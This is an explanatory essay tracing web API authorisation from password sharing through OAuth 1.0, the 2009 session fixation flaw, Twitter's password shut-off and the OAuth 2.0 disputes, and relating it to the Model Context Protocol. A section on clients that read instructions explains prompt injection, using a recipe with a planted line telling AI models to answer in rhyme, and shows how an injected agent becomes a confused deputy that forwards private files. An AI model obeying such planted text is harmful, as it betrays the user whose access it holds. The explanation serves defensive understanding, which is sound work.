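# What the history of web API authorisation predicts for agent tool protocols

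## How web APIs grant access and what agent tool protocols add

An application programming interface (API) lets one program use another program's data or functions. A photo-sharing site, for instance, can offer a web API that lets other companies' programs list, fetch or delete its users' pictures. An outside program needs a user's authority before it touches that user's pictures, and the site needs a way to check that the program has it. At first, web services let outside programs log in with users' passwords. Since 2007 they have moved to OAuth, a family of open specifications for delegated authorisation, in which a user lets a program act on an account, within limits, without giving it the password.

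AI agents, meaning AI models that carry out tasks by calling other programs, now need the same kind of authority. An agent tool protocol is a shared format that agents use to find and call outside tools. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. By July 2026 developers were downloading its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project blog. MCP takes most of its authorisation rules from OAuth, so OAuth's history gives some basis for estimating how long MCP's rules will take to settle and what they will look like when they do.

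### What goes wrong with a shared password

Before OAuth, a Twitter app that offered statistics about an account would commonly ask for the account's password and log in as the user. Parecki's *Background*, the opening chapter of a guide to building OAuth servers, describes this practice and its problems. The app gained full access to the account and could even change the password. The user could not restrict the app, for example by letting it read but not post, or by limiting its access to a week. The only way to revoke the app's access was to change the password, which users are reluctant to do and which also locks out every other program that uses it.

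Even an honest, careful developer holds far more power than the job needs, and has to keep the user's password somewhere to log in again. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) points out that programs typically stored it as readable text, so a break-in at any one of them exposed the password and all the data it protected. The latest draft of its successor, *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), adds that people often reuse passwords, which spreads the damage to unrelated services.

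### One OAuth grant, step by step

OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a string that a program presents to an API to prove that it has a grant of access. Hardt's example is a user who wants a printing service to print private photos from a photo-sharing site. Four parties take part:

| OAuth role | What the party does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Resource owner | Decides whether to grant access | The user |
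| Client | Asks for access on the user's behalf | The printing service |
| Authorisation server | Asks the user for consent and issues tokens | The photo site's login service |
| Resource server | Holds the data and checks the token | The photo site's API |

"Client" here means a program and never a customer. One company often runs both servers.

Client registration identifies the client to the authorisation server before the grant begins. A developer can register the printing service by hand, the service can register itself with an automated request, or the server can read a document that the service publishes about itself. In each case, the server obtains an identifier for the client and the web address to which it may send users back.

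1. **Request.** The user clicks a button to print photos. The printing service sends the user's browser to the authorisation server with its identifier, its return address and a scope, which is a label for the actions it wants to perform (here, reading photos). It also invents a random secret and sends a scrambled version from which nobody can recover the original.
2. **Consent.** The authorisation server asks the user to log in on its own page and shows what the printing service wants. The printing service never sees the password.
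3. **Code.** If the user agrees, the authorisation server sends the browser back to the printing service with a short-lived authorisation code.
4. **Token.** The printing service sends the code straight to the authorisation server, together with the original secret. The server scrambles the secret, compares the result with what it received in the first step, and returns an access token.
5. **API call.** The printing service asks the API for the photos and attaches the token.
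6. **Check.** The API verifies that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers reading photos, then returns them. A request to delete a photo with the same token fails.

The authorisation server sends a code in the third step, instead of the token itself, because that step passes through the user's browser, where other software might see the token. Exchanging the code for the token later lets the token travel directly between the two companies' machines. The random secret protects this exchange, a technique called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). As Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, someone who intercepts the code cannot exchange it for a token without the secret.

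The grant fixes each problem with sharing a password. Its scope limits what the printing service can do, its expiry date limits how long the service can do it, and the user can cancel it without changing the password or affecting any other program's access. For longer jobs, the authorisation server may also issue a refresh token, which the client can exchange for new access tokens but never sends to the API. Hardt and colleagues also note that because only the authorisation server handles logins, it can add a second login factor or drop passwords altogether without any change to the client.

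Two weaknesses remain. First, most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, including a thief. Second, the last step checks only the token, so the API can confirm that the printing service may read the photos but not that the user wanted these photos read today. The second weakness hardly matters for a printing service, because its developers decided in advance what it does with its access.

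### Who writes the rules

A grant works across companies only if they all follow the same specification. OAuth's specification comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that publishes most internet standards. It issues its final documents as numbered RFCs (short for "request for comments").

An RFC begins as an Internet-Draft. Anyone may submit an individual draft, which by custom has its author's surname in the file name (Farrel, 2020, *Handling and Adoption of I-Ds by WGs*). It has no formal status. According to *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a proposed update of the IETF's procedures, a draft may become a standard or "may sink from sight", and it expires if nobody changes it for six months. A working group, which is an open group devoted to one topic, may adopt the draft. Under IETF guidance, the original authors then lose formal control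 of the text, and the group revises it, often many times.

The chairs of an IETF working group judge whether it has reached rough consensus, rather than holding a vote. Their judgement depends on whether the group has properly considered the technical objections. According to the IETF's training slides for newcomers, a group might lack rough consensus with a hundred people in favour and five against, but might have it with five in favour and a hundred against. Once the group agrees, a supervising area director reviews the draft and the whole IETF gets a last chance to comment, usually for two weeks, according to the HTTP Working Group's guide for contributors. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG) then decides whether to approve it. The RFC Editor's *How RFCs Are Created* warns that a draft can go back for more work at any of these stages or never be published as an RFC.

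RFCs differ in status. A Proposed Standard is a stable text that has had significant review, and is the entry level of the standards track. An Internet Standard also has a record of successful use. A Best Current Practice sets out the community's agreed advice, and an Informational RFC is published for reference and is not a standard. OAuth 1.0 was an Informational RFC, so OAuth 2.0, published in October 2012, was the first version on the standards track.

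Revising OAuth is slow. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2020), which consolidates OAuth 2.0 and its later corrections, was circulating as an individual draft in July 2020. In September 2026 it was at working group draft 16, and the group planned to send it to the IESG that December.

A company that owns an API can skip all this, write the rules alone and change them whenever it likes. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) began that way at Anthropic and now sits under LF Projects, a legal arm of the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. MCP's governance document reserves no seats for companies. It gives final authority to two named lead maintainers, who can veto any decision. A group of core maintainers meets every two weeks to vote on proposals. Under the *SEP Guidelines*, a proposal needs a sponsoring working group and a functioning prototype,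 and most changes to the protocol's behaviour also need an automated test. The IETF, by contrast, usually requires no running code for a Proposed Standard.

MCP also moves much faster than the IETF. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) schedules new versions for every March and September, starting on 30 March 2027, and a proposal that is not ready waits for the next version. The trade-off is a narrower review, in which a few people can decide a dispute. MCP still depends partly on the IETF's timetable, because its July 2026 authorisation rules require OAuth 2.1 and cite draft 13, which the IETF had not yet approved.

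### Hosts, clients and servers in MCP

MCP divides the work among hosts, clients and servers. The host is the AI application that the user sees, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. A server is a program that offers tools to agents through MCP. The host creates a separate component, called a client, to talk to each server. The Model Context Protocol architecture page makes the host responsible for consent and security policy. The host also keeps the full conversation, and each server should receive only the part it needs.

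In a typical exchange, the client requests a list of tools from the server. The list gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it takes. The host passes this list to the AI model. If the user then asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model can choose a weather tool and fill in the city. The host routes the call to the right server, and the result goes back into the conversation. The tool's description and its result both become part of the model's input.

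"Server" refers to a program's role, and the program can run either on the user's own machine or remotely. The Model Context Protocol documentation gives an example of each. A filesystem server, which lets an agent work with files, runs on the user's machine, where the host starts it and exchanges messages with it directly. The server for Sentry, a service that tracks software errors, runs on Sentry's machines, and many users' clients reach it over the network.

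The protection a server needs depends on where it runs. Zhou and colleagues describe a local server as inside the same trust boundary as the host, so installing one means trusting it much like any other program on the machine. A remote server is exposed to the open network and needs the defences of any web application. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* specification, authorisation is optional overall, and local servers should take their credentials from the machine they run on. For remote servers, the specification defines an OAuth grant in which the MCP client is the OAuth client and the MCP server is the resource server.

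A remote MCP server often needs access to another service. One that lets an agent read a user's Slack messages, for example, must itself get access to Slack, so it is both a resource server to the agent and an OAuth client to Slack. Zhou and colleagues closely examined 119 OAuth-enabled servers and found that 81 delegated access to an outside service in this way. These servers have to manage two grants, usually across three organisations, whereas the printing service had only one.

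### Clients that read instructions

The larger change is that an agent decides what to do next based on what it reads, some of which comes from strangers, whereas a client such as a printing service does what its developers programmed.

Prompt injection is text in the material an AI model reads that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page with a soup recipe, where the cook has added a line telling AI models to answer in rhyme. The model receives the user's request and the recipe as one run of text, and it writes the summary in rhyme, following a line it should only have summarised.

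A confused deputy is a program with legitimate access that is tricked into using that access for someone else. Suppose an office's booking program is allowed to edit every employee's calendar. A visitor, who isn't allowed to edit any of them, asks it to move Maria's lunch from noon to one. The program confirms that it has the right to change Maria's calendar and moves the lunch, without checking whether the visitor has that right. The problem is older than AI, but Zhou and colleagues count it among the threats to MCP servers that hold access to a second service.

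Prompt injection can turn an agent into a confused deputy. An agent that follows instructions in a hostile email and forwards private files to the sender may still pass every OAuth check, because its token is valid and has the right scope, and the user approved the client. Narrow scopes limit the harm, but no step in OAuth checks what prompted the agent to make a request.

### Five milestones for dating a case

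Histories of security rules are hard to compare when "adopted" or "secure" can refer to any of several dates. Using five narrower milestones avoids most of this ambiguity.

| Milestone | What counts | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| First common specification | The first final text that independent providers can all implement | One company's private scheme |
| First flaw found in the specification itself | Public disclosure of a weakness that remains even when developers follow the text correctly | A coding mistake, or a token stolen from one company |
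| Formal standard | A standards body's publication of the text as a standard | A draft, or an Informational RFC |
| Shut-off of the insecure method | The date on which a provider stops accepting the old method | An announcement, or a new method offered beside the old one |
| Consolidated security advice | One document in which the responsible body gathers the known attacks and defences | Scattered warnings and blog posts |

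OAuth reached the first milestone at the end of 2007, when its community declared version 1.0 final, and the third in October 2012. MCP reached the first in November 2024. Its later releases do not count towards the third because they come from the project's own maintainers.

The five milestones need not come in this order, and each provider has its own shut-off date. Only the shut-off takes the insecure method out of use, since a service can support OAuth, follow the formal standard and publish good security advice while still accepting passwords from any program that sends them.

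## Twitter, shared passwords and OAuth 1.0, 2006 to 2010

Before OAuth existed, several large web companies let outside programs into user accounts without a password. Flickr, the photo-sharing site, gave each program its own token, which users could limit or cancel. Google began developing a similar scheme, AuthSub, in the summer of 2005, and hundreds of websites later used it, according to Google's *OAuth for Secure Mashups* (2008). Yahoo had BBAuth, AOL had OpenAuth, and Facebook and Microsoft had their own schemes. Code written for one scheme did not work with any other.

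Chris Messina, a designer who helped organise the OAuth project, explained why this was a serious problem for small developers in *Announcing OAuth 1.0 Public Draft 1*, from September 2007. A developer who wanted data from several services had to write separate code for each scheme, and few had the time. Most asked users for their passwords instead, because that worked everywhere. Messina thought any company could design its own token scheme, and that the hard part was getting them all to adopt the same one.

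### Drafting a common protocol

Around November 2006 Blaine Cook, Twitter's chief architect, began looking for a way to let outside programs use Twitter's API without users' passwords. By April 2007, according to Parecki, Cook wanted something like the Flickr, Google and Yahoo schemes, "but published as an open standard", with shared software libraries. The group that formed around the idea was largely made up of people working on OpenID, which lets someone log in to one website with an account at another.

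OpenID let people log in to one site through an account at another, which left them with no local password to give to programs that required one. Ma.gnolia, a bookmarking site, had members who logged in this way and so could not use its desktop widgets. Twitter could not adopt OpenID while its API required a username and password. Both companies therefore needed the new protocol for their own products, apart from any concern about security.

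Flickr already had a good authorisation scheme for its own API, but one of its engineers wanted people to be able to share Flickr photos on Twitter without giving Flickr their Twitter passwords. The engineer's memoir, Laughing Meme's *Flickr, Twitter, OAuth*, describes a late night when the group compared the best existing schemes, chose the smallest set of features compatible with them, and wrote it down on half a page. This became the first draft of OAuth, and many of that night's decisions, along with some of its mistakes, survived into the final version.

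People from Google and AOL joined over the following months. Google already had AuthSub, but AuthSub gave access only to Google accounts, so Google mainly needed other companies to adopt a common protocol. AOL and MySpace could then build small programs that showed their users' mailboxes on iGoogle, Google's customisable start page, with those users' permission. Independent developers could use the same code with every participating provider.

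By August 2007 the group had a draft and client software that worked with a private prototype of Twitter's API. Twitter, Ma.gnolia, Pownce, Jaiku and Dopplr, all small companies at the time, were among the first to promise support. The final text, planned for 1 October, came out on 4 December 2007. In a post on the final draft, Messina described four months of regular meetings and a constant effort to keep out extra features. He credited online collaboration tools with letting such a small group work so quickly. The drafters left each company to decide how its users logged in and how finely those users could limit a program's access.

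OAuth 1.0 worked much like the printing-service grant, with two differences. First, the client fetched a temporary "request token" from the provider before sending the user to approve the request, and exchanged it for an access token afterwards. Second, the client signed each API call with a code calculated from the call's contents and two secrets, one belonging to the client and one issued with the token. The provider repeated the calculation to check the code. Cook (2009) argued that signing mattered on public wifi, where an eavesdropper could pick up a Twitter user's password every few minutes. OAuth 2.0 later dropped the signatures.

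### Why Twitter kept accepting passwords

Twitter had a working prototype in August 2007 but accepted passwords for three more years. Its API used HTTP Basic Authentication, in which a program sends the username and password with every request. Alex Payne, who led the API team, told TechRadar's *Exposed* that this followed an existing web standard and let developers get started "without much fuss".

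That ease helped the API spread before OAuth was ready. In August 2008 the web developer Simon Willison quoted Cook as saying that OAuth had taken longer to finish than Twitter's API had taken to become popular. As a result, many users' passwords were already "scattered pretty carelessly around the web". Most of Twitter's traffic came from outside sites and applications, so switching off password access would have broken much of the service.

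Payne also objected to OAuth itself, and Messina reproduced his objections in *Twitter and the Password Anti-Pattern*, written around January 2009. He argued that novice users would get lost when an application sent them to a browser to log in and then back again, and that attackers could imitate this process to steal passwords. Developers would also need new and only half-mature tools, which would "greatly increase the barrier to entry" for Twitter's API. Messina accepted these as good points but complained that Twitter had stayed away from the forums where other companies were trying to solve these problems.

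Some evidence supported the first objection. When Pownce put OAuth into its iPhone application, three of the four App Store reviews that Willison collected complained about the browser step, even though he thought Pownce had done it very well. Four reviews are a tiny sample, but they suggest why a company with many more users hesitated.

FriendFeed, another social site, used a simpler method. It gave each user a second, less powerful password for outside programs, and somebody suggested the same idea to Twitter in November 2008. But Messina pointed out that users had to remember two secrets, and that the service could not distinguish one program from another, so all of them had the same access.

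Other companies did this too. In September 2008 Willison found Google asking its users for their Hotmail, Yahoo and AOL passwords to import contacts, although Yahoo and Hotmail both offered a safe alternative. According to Gray (2009), Payne asked why nobody was putting similar pressure on Amazon, whose iPhone application collected passwords for accounts with credit cards attached. Even after Twitter introduced OAuth, it kept asking new users for their email passwords to find their friends. A company that collected email passwords got the contacts, while users and their email providers bore most of the risk.

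### Would OAuth have stopped the January 2009 incidents?

Three incidents at the start of January 2009 turned password sharing into a public argument. The first involved Twply, an add-on that asked for users' Twitter passwords. It collected more than 800, and its owner auctioned it within 24 hours for $1,200, according to Bokardo's *The Curious Case of Twitter and Twply* (2009). Willison (2009) noted in an update that the sale did not include the passwords. Users, however, had no control over whether it did.

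The second was a phishing campaign, which tried to trick people into typing their passwords into a fake page. SC Media described private messages that promised a "funny blog about you" and linked to the page, and estimated that the attackers might have captured thousands of accounts.

In the third, an attacker used Twitter's internal support tools to take over accounts, including Barack Obama's. Cook at first thought an administrator had given a password to an outside program. Willison published that explanation but withdrew it later the same day, after Payne said that the attacker had guessed the password. The US Federal Trade Commission later confirmed that the attacker had used an automated guessing tool, as TechRadar's *FTC warns Twitter over weak easily guessable admin passwords* reported.

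Twitter was planning a closed trial of OAuth that month, but its *Monday Morning Madness* (2009) argued that OAuth would have prevented neither the phishing nor the account takeovers. This seems right, because people who use OAuth still have a Twitter password they can type into a fake page, and the administrator's weak password had nothing to do with the API.

Twply is a better argument for OAuth, though still only a partial one. Bokardo complained that Twply posted an advertisement from users' accounts even when they had declined to support it, and an OAuth token with permission to post would have allowed the same thing. A comment that Willison quoted on 5 January said that a malicious program with read and write access "can do most evil things a user might be worried about". However, OAuth would have kept users' passwords from Twply, and Twitter could have cut Twply off without asking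 800 people to change their passwords.

Messina argued that each legitimate program that asks for a password makes the next request look normal, even if it comes from a phisher. Payne thought OAuth might teach an equally bad habit by regularly sending people from an application to a login page. Both arguments rested on intuition about how users behave. The official specification later included the same concern as Payne's, warning that users might grow so used to these redirects that attackers could exploit the habit.

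### The session fixation flaw

By April 2009 Twitter had opened its OAuth support to all developers as a public trial, and about 30 companies offered OAuth in some form. That month several people discovered a flaw in version 1.0 that affected all of these companies, including those that had followed the specification correctly. Using the example of the printing service and the photo site, the attack worked as follows.

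1. **The attacker starts a request.** The attacker logs in to their own account at the printing service, which is honest, and asks to connect it to the photo site. The printing service fetches a request token and produces a link to the photo site's approval page, with the token inside the link.
2. **The attacker passes the link on.** Instead of following the link, the attacker saves it and persuades a victim to click on it, perhaps by putting it in a blog post that recommends the printing service.
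3. **The victim approves.** The link opens the photo site's real approval page, which correctly names the printing service. The victim logs in and agrees.
4. **The attacker finishes.** The attacker returns to the printing service with the saved request token, which now counts as approved. The printing service exchanges it for an access token and attaches that to the attacker's account.

The attacker can now see the victim's photos through the printing service without ever seeing the victim's password or the access token. Checking the web address would not protect the victim, because every page is genuine. The OAuth community's later advisory, quoted in Liquidmatrix Security Digest, concluded that a victim could not detect the attack.

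The underlying mistake was that the request token existed before the approval and did not change afterwards. The photo site could confirm that somebody had approved the request, and the printing service could confirm that somebody had come back, but neither could check whether it was the same person. Careful programming by the client could not fully solve this. Dossy's *Guess it's time to wait for OAuth 1.1* reports that Eran Hammer-Lahav, the specification's editor, showed that an attacker could still intervene after the victim approved the request and before the victim's browser returned to the client.

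Revision A of the specification added a code called a verifier. When a person approves access, the provider creates the verifier and sends it to the client through that person's browser. The client must then present it with the request token. In the attack above, the verifier goes to the victim's browser, so the attacker can no longer complete the fourth step with the saved token alone. The authorisation code in OAuth 2.0 does the same job.

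A second change protected the verifier on its way back to the client. In version 1.0, the approval link could include the return address, which an attacker could then edit. *Updating Ruby OAuth Consumers to 1.0a* (mojodna, 2009) explained that the client now had to supply the address in its first request to the provider, and the provider had to confirm receiving it.

The client still has to check that the person who comes back meant to complete that particular request. If the victim's browser delivers the verifier and a printing service without this check attaches the resulting access to whichever account started the request, the attacker gains access to the victim's data.

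### From private warning to public repair

Dossy, a developer who was adding OAuth to a Twitter application, raised a related weakness on Twitter's developer list on 16 April 2009 and on the OAuth list the next day, a Friday. Dossy later suspected that these posts had prompted the response and felt slighted at not being credited. Hammer-Lahav replied that he had heard of the threat from someone else that same Friday, and that people had described most aspects of it as early as November 2008. Nobody had combined them into a complete attack until that week.

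Hammer-Lahav first thought the flaw was in Twitter's software. He realised it was in the protocol while talking to colleagues at an industry gathering in California, according to *How the OAuth Security Battle Was Won, Open Web Style* (2009), a ReadWriteWeb article that the blog webdailyfind copied. Nobody was formally responsible for OAuth's security. With Messina's help, he contacted all 30 listed providers, about half of which had staff at the event, and asked them to keep the flaw secret for a week. Fifty people joined a private email list. Engineers from Yahoo and Google checked fixes for small companies that had no security staff, and Yahoo, his employer at the time, paid for Hammer-Lahav's work.

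Twitter disabled OAuth without saying why. Dossy dates this to 20 April and Liquidmatrix to the morning of 22 April. Developers complained loudly, and later on 22 April Payne (2009) explained in *Twitter's official comment on our disabling of OAuth* that the providers had agreed to hide even the existence of a flaw until all of them were ready. Payne also reminded developers that OAuth was still on trial and that Twitter had never told them to rely on it alone. Twitter could switch it off partly because passwords still worked. Yahoo, by contrast, blocked new authorisations and left existing ones running, according to a statement posted on WebmasterWorld (2009). Its location service, Fire Eagle, had no alternative API.

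The advisory appeared on 23 April, sixteen months after the final text of version 1.0. Twitter restored OAuth the same day with a temporary fix. Sanford, one of its API developers, said that request tokens would expire sooner and that Twitter would ignore any return address in the link, sending users only to the address each developer had registered. This made the attack harder but did not remove the flaw. Revision A followed on 24 June.

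Updating the software that relied on the old text took much longer. Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system, did not ship a corrected OAuth library for the Perl programming language until 15 October, according to *perl-net-oauth* (2009). In January 2010, nine months after the advisory, the developer Hedlund (2010) asked in *Confused about OAuth 1.0 vs 1.0a and Twitter API docs* why Twitter's documentation still directed people to the flawed version. None of the sample programs Hedlund had checked supported the verifier.

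The private response worked well for a group of this size, but Hammer-Lahav did not expect it to work again. He told ReadWriteWeb that within a year, so many businesses would depend on the providers that a few volunteers could not coordinate everyone quietly.

Security specialists were less impressed. Lawson (2009) wrote in *OAuth vulnerabilities, and insane partial disclosure people* that "the overlap between web 2.0 and cryptographers 1.0 is the empty set." This was harsh, but session fixation was a known type of attack, described in a paper published in 2002, and OAuth's early security review had been thin. In an interview at an IETF meeting in March 2009, a month before the flaw emerged, Hammer-Lahav admitted that two or three people from two companies had reviewed the protocol (Adams, 2009, *Bringing OAuth to the IETF*).

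### OAuth goes to the IETF

The group had approached the IETF in 2008 partly to get a better review and partly to gain credibility. Cook told Adams that large businesses wanted to use OAuth but would not trust a security protocol from "just a bunch of Web guys". These businesses also worried about wasted effort. Hammer-Lahav estimated that a big company needed six to eight months to build OAuth into its products, and the community could change the specification during that time.

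The group chose the IETF over other standards bodies mainly because anyone could take part without a membership fee, so nobody who had worked on OAuth would have to drop out. Hammer-Lahav had spent six months negotiating terms with the original contributors so that others could use their work freely. But he was wary of losing control, and said that many of the original authors would probably leave if the IETF took the protocol in an extreme direction.

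The IETF published *The OAuth 1.0 Protocol* (Hammer-Lahav, 2010) as RFC 5849 in April 2010. It documented Revision A, corrected some errors and tightened a few rules. For example, it required clients to use an encrypted connection when fetching tokens, which the community's text had only recommended. An IETF working group was already preparing a successor to OAuth 1.0 for the standards track.

### Turning passwords off

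In December 2009 Twitter announced that it would stop accepting passwords from outside programs the following June, and it later postponed the date to August. *Twitter API & the Basic Auth Shutdown* (Singletary, 2010), a message from a Twitter developer advocate, gave the final schedule on 13 August 2010. Programs that used passwords could make 150 requests for data an hour. Twitter would cut this limit by 15 every weekday from 17 August until it reached zero on 30 August. Programs that used OAuth were allowed 350 requests an hour.

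The gradual cut in the hourly limits made neglected programs fail a little more each day, which gave their owners a reason to act before the deadline. Twitter also switched password access off for ten minutes at a time as a test. But posting was exempt from the hourly limits, so a program that only sent tweets could stop working at the deadline without warning, unless it had tried to post during a test.

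Twitter turned passwords off at 16:26 UTC on 31 August by setting the hourly limit to zero. This was almost 33 months after OAuth's final text and nearly four years after Cook started looking for an alternative.

In the replies to Singletary (2010), *On the demise of basic authentication*, a hobbyist who ran scripts for 11 Twitter accounts reported receiving an email about the change on 2 September, two days after it had happened. Another user replied that there had been plenty of notice, but that user had long been on the developer list and had heard about it there. The hobbyist's scripts ran with no user present to approve a request, and the page Twitter had provided did not explain how to get a token for them. A volunteer solved the problem in a few lines, using four values that the hobbyist could copy from a different Twitter page. Singletary had acknowledged in the August message that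 the change made Twitter's API significantly harder to use.

### Problems that remained

An OAuth 1.0 client proves its identity with a secret, which works only if the client can keep it hidden. A website stores the secret on its own machines, but a desktop or phone application carries a copy onto every user's device, where anyone with the right tools can extract it and pose as that application. Hammer-Lahav's RFC warned providers not to rely on the secret alone. Many developers still had little choice but to include it in their applications, and *1000 Ways To Die In Mobile OAuth* (Tian, 2016) reports that the secret for Pinterest's Twitter connection was written into its phone application. A provider that cancels a leaked secret also disconnects everyone who uses the real application.

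Limits on access were also crude. OAuth 1.0 had no standard way to express scopes, so each provider had to invent its own. Developers could register a program with Twitter as read-only or read-write, so a program that only needed to post an occasional link got much broader access.

The Register (2009) reported in November that OAuth tokens kept working after a Twitter user changed the account's password. This was partly deliberate, since one of OAuth's advantages was that users could change a password without disconnecting every program. But if an account had been broken into, changing the password no longer locked out an attacker who held a token. The user also had to find and cancel the token, and Twitter did not make this clear.

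Some supporters thought such complaints required better design by Twitter, not a change to the protocol. Benlog's *an unwarranted bashing of Twitter's oAuth* (2010) took this view of two other criticisms, that logging out was confusing and that users had too few clues about which applications to trust.

The shut-off also gave Twitter more control over developers. Under OAuth, each developer had to register a program with Twitter, and every call carried that program's identifier. Cook had counted this as a security benefit, because Twitter could tell programs apart and trust the ones that kept their secrets. But Twitter could also slow down or block any one program for any reason, and after August 2010 the developer could not fall back on passwords. Twitter had already cut developers off abruptly over the flaw in April 2009. By Hammer-Lahav's account, it disabled OAuth within 30 seconds of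 his phone call, without notice to developers who had built businesses on it.

Twitter seems to have made an exception for its own software. In September 2010, a reader commenting on *Problems with Twitter's OAuth Authentication System* (Schneier, 2010) pointed out that Twitter's API still accepted passwords from any program that labelled its requests as coming from Twitter's Android application.

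## OAuth 2.0 and its repairs, 2010 to 2026

OAuth 1.0 meant users didn't have to give out their passwords, but developers found it hard to implement because the client had to sign every API call. To produce a signature, the client encoded the call's method, web address and parameters in a prescribed way, sorted them, joined them into a single string and combined that string with its two secrets. If the client and the provider encoded even a space differently, their signatures did not match, and the mismatch did not show which character had caused it.

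A Dark Reading article on OAuth's troubles lists badly implemented signatures and broken software libraries among the faults of version 1.0. Developers made similar complaints in *oAuth 2.0 / Eran Hammer's Resignation*, an online discussion that Willmott (2012) started. One of them, Jesse Emery, thought web developers hated signatures even after getting them to work, because they could no longer open an API address in a browser and see the response.

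Large providers had another reason to drop signatures. To check a signature, a provider has to look up the client's secret and the token's secret on every call. OAuth 2.0 lets the authorisation server write the user's permissions into the token and protect it against tampering, so any machine behind the API can check the token without consulting a database. But the provider cannot easily cancel such a token, so it has to expire quickly and the client has to keep fetching new ones.

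### Signatures and bearer tokens compared

OAuth 2.0 replaced the signature with a bearer token sent over Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption used for "https" web addresses. The two methods protect against different threats.

| What goes wrong | Signed call, no encryption | Bearer token over TLS |
|---|---|---|
| Someone on the same wifi reads the call | They see the data and the token but cannot sign new calls | They see neither |
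| Someone alters the call on its way | The provider rejects it if the change affects a signed part | The connection detects the change |
| The token leaks from a log or a web address | It is useless without the two secrets | It works for whoever finds it |
| The client connects to an impostor because its developer switched off certificate checks | The impostor gets one signed call but not the secrets | The impostor gets a token it can reuse until it expires |
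| An intruder copies everything the client has stored | The intruder can sign calls | The intruder can use the tokens |

A client could both sign its calls and encrypt them. The dispute was over whether signing was still worth the trouble once TLS was in place.

Eran Hammer-Lahav, the editor of OAuth 1.0, criticised bearer tokens in a 2010 article. A blog post in reply, *OAuth 2.0 Bearer tokens*, went through the threats he had raised, such as developers turning off certificate checks when they encounter a faulty certificate. The post argued that OAuth 2.0 already dealt with these threats, but left open whether TLS needed a second line of defence.

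### From WRAP to the 2012 standard

Dark Reading reports that Yahoo, Microsoft and Google designed the Web Resource Authorization Protocol (WRAP) because OAuth 1.0 did not scale to their volume of traffic, and later abandoned it in favour of OAuth 2.0. The new version adopted WRAP's main ideas, short-lived bearer tokens and reliance on TLS.

Hammer-Lahav, Recordon and Hardt (2010) published the IETF working group's first draft, *The OAuth 2.0 Protocol*, on 29 April 2010, the same month in which OAuth 1.0 became an RFC. Hammer-Lahav then worked for Yahoo and Recordon for Facebook. After more than 30 drafts, the IETF published the final text in October 2012 as RFC 6749, which sets out how a client obtains a token, and RFC 6750, which explains how to use a bearer token.

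OAuth 1.0 had offered one procedure for every client. RFC 6749 defined four, which it called grant types:

- **Authorisation code.** This is the procedure in the printing-service example.
- **Implicit.** The authorisation server sends the token itself through the browser, for clients that run entirely inside a web page.
- **Password.** The user types their password into the client, which exchanges it for a token.
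- **Client credentials.** The client asks for access on its own behalf, with no user involved.

The password grant brought back the practice of users giving their passwords to clients, which OAuth was meant to end. A client no longer had to store the password after exchanging it for a token, but the user still had to trust the client with it.

### Hammer's resignation and the reply

Eran Hammer (formerly Hammer-Lahav), the main editor of the OAuth 2.0 RFCs, resigned in June 2012 and removed his name before they were published. He explained why on 26 July in *OAuth 2.0 and the Road to Hell* (saved in full by Strubbl, 2017). He had worked on the specification for three years and called it the biggest professional disappointment of his career.

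He made three main criticisms. The first was that OAuth 2.0 was less secure than version 1.0, because it relied on TLS alone and no longer tied a token to the client that obtained it. He accepted that a developer with a deep understanding of web security could build something safe with it, but expected most to fail.

The second was that OAuth 2.0 did not make different companies' software work together. The working group had left many choices open, including the token type, the grant types and how clients prove their identity, so "pretty much anything can be called OAuth 2.0 compliant". Facebook was still using draft 12, which was about eighteen months old. It had no reason to update, because a client written for Facebook would not work elsewhere anyway.

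Hammer's third criticism was that the web developers behind OAuth 1.0 had left the group after its first year, and companies that sold software to large organisations had taken over writing OAuth 2.0. These companies wanted a framework that they could fit around their existing systems and, in some cases, sell consulting services for.

Hannes Tschofenig, a co-chair of the working group, replied on the IETF's general mailing list three days later. In *Re: Oauth blog post*, Tschofenig (2012) wrote that an editor had stepped down because the group disagreed with some of his design decisions, particularly one about security, and that this happened in other groups too. He blamed the media, and people who had mostly never taken part, for turning the post into an attack on the whole IETF.

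That was a fair point about procedure, but it did not address Hammer's technical criticisms. Tschofenig came closer in a later message, which Bray (2012) quoted in an email to the list. Tschofenig argued that most people who use TLS never read its specification, and that web developers should likewise be able to use an OAuth library without reading the RFC or implementing it themselves.

Willmott had raised a problem with this in the developers' discussion. People can write good shared libraries for a fixed specification and keep improving them, but not if every provider does something slightly different. Mike Schinkel, another participant, had found that each OAuth 2.0 service he used worked differently. A developer who had spent weeks writing a library for draft 30 agreed with parts of Hammer's criticism in a post that borrowed his title, *OAuth 2.0 and the road to Hell* (2012). The developer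 found the draft badly organised and wanted signatures back.

Hammer's charge about interoperability has held up best, and the working group had already largely conceded it. RFC 6749 warns that it is "likely to produce a wide range of noninteroperable implementations", and names three parts that it leaves partly or wholly undefined: how clients register, what a given authorisation server can do, and how to find its addresses. Hardt and colleagues dropped the warning from the OAuth 2.1 draft of September 2026 but still list the same three gaps, along with optional extensions that now fill some of them. Hammer also complained that nobody could tell how long a token might be. A new section in the same draft sets no maximum but says that whoever issues a value should document its length.

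The evidence for blaming large organisations alone is weaker. Jordan Reed, who built software for them, told Willmott's group that early drafts had set out exactly how to combine OAuth with SAML, a login standard common in big companies. His company would have loved that, but other organisations wanted the same for the systems they used, and the text became more abstract until it no longer helped his company either. Jon Moore, another participant, thought the real failure was that the OAuth working group could not agree and wrote a framework instead of deciding. Hammer's list of unsettled choices supports Moore's view.

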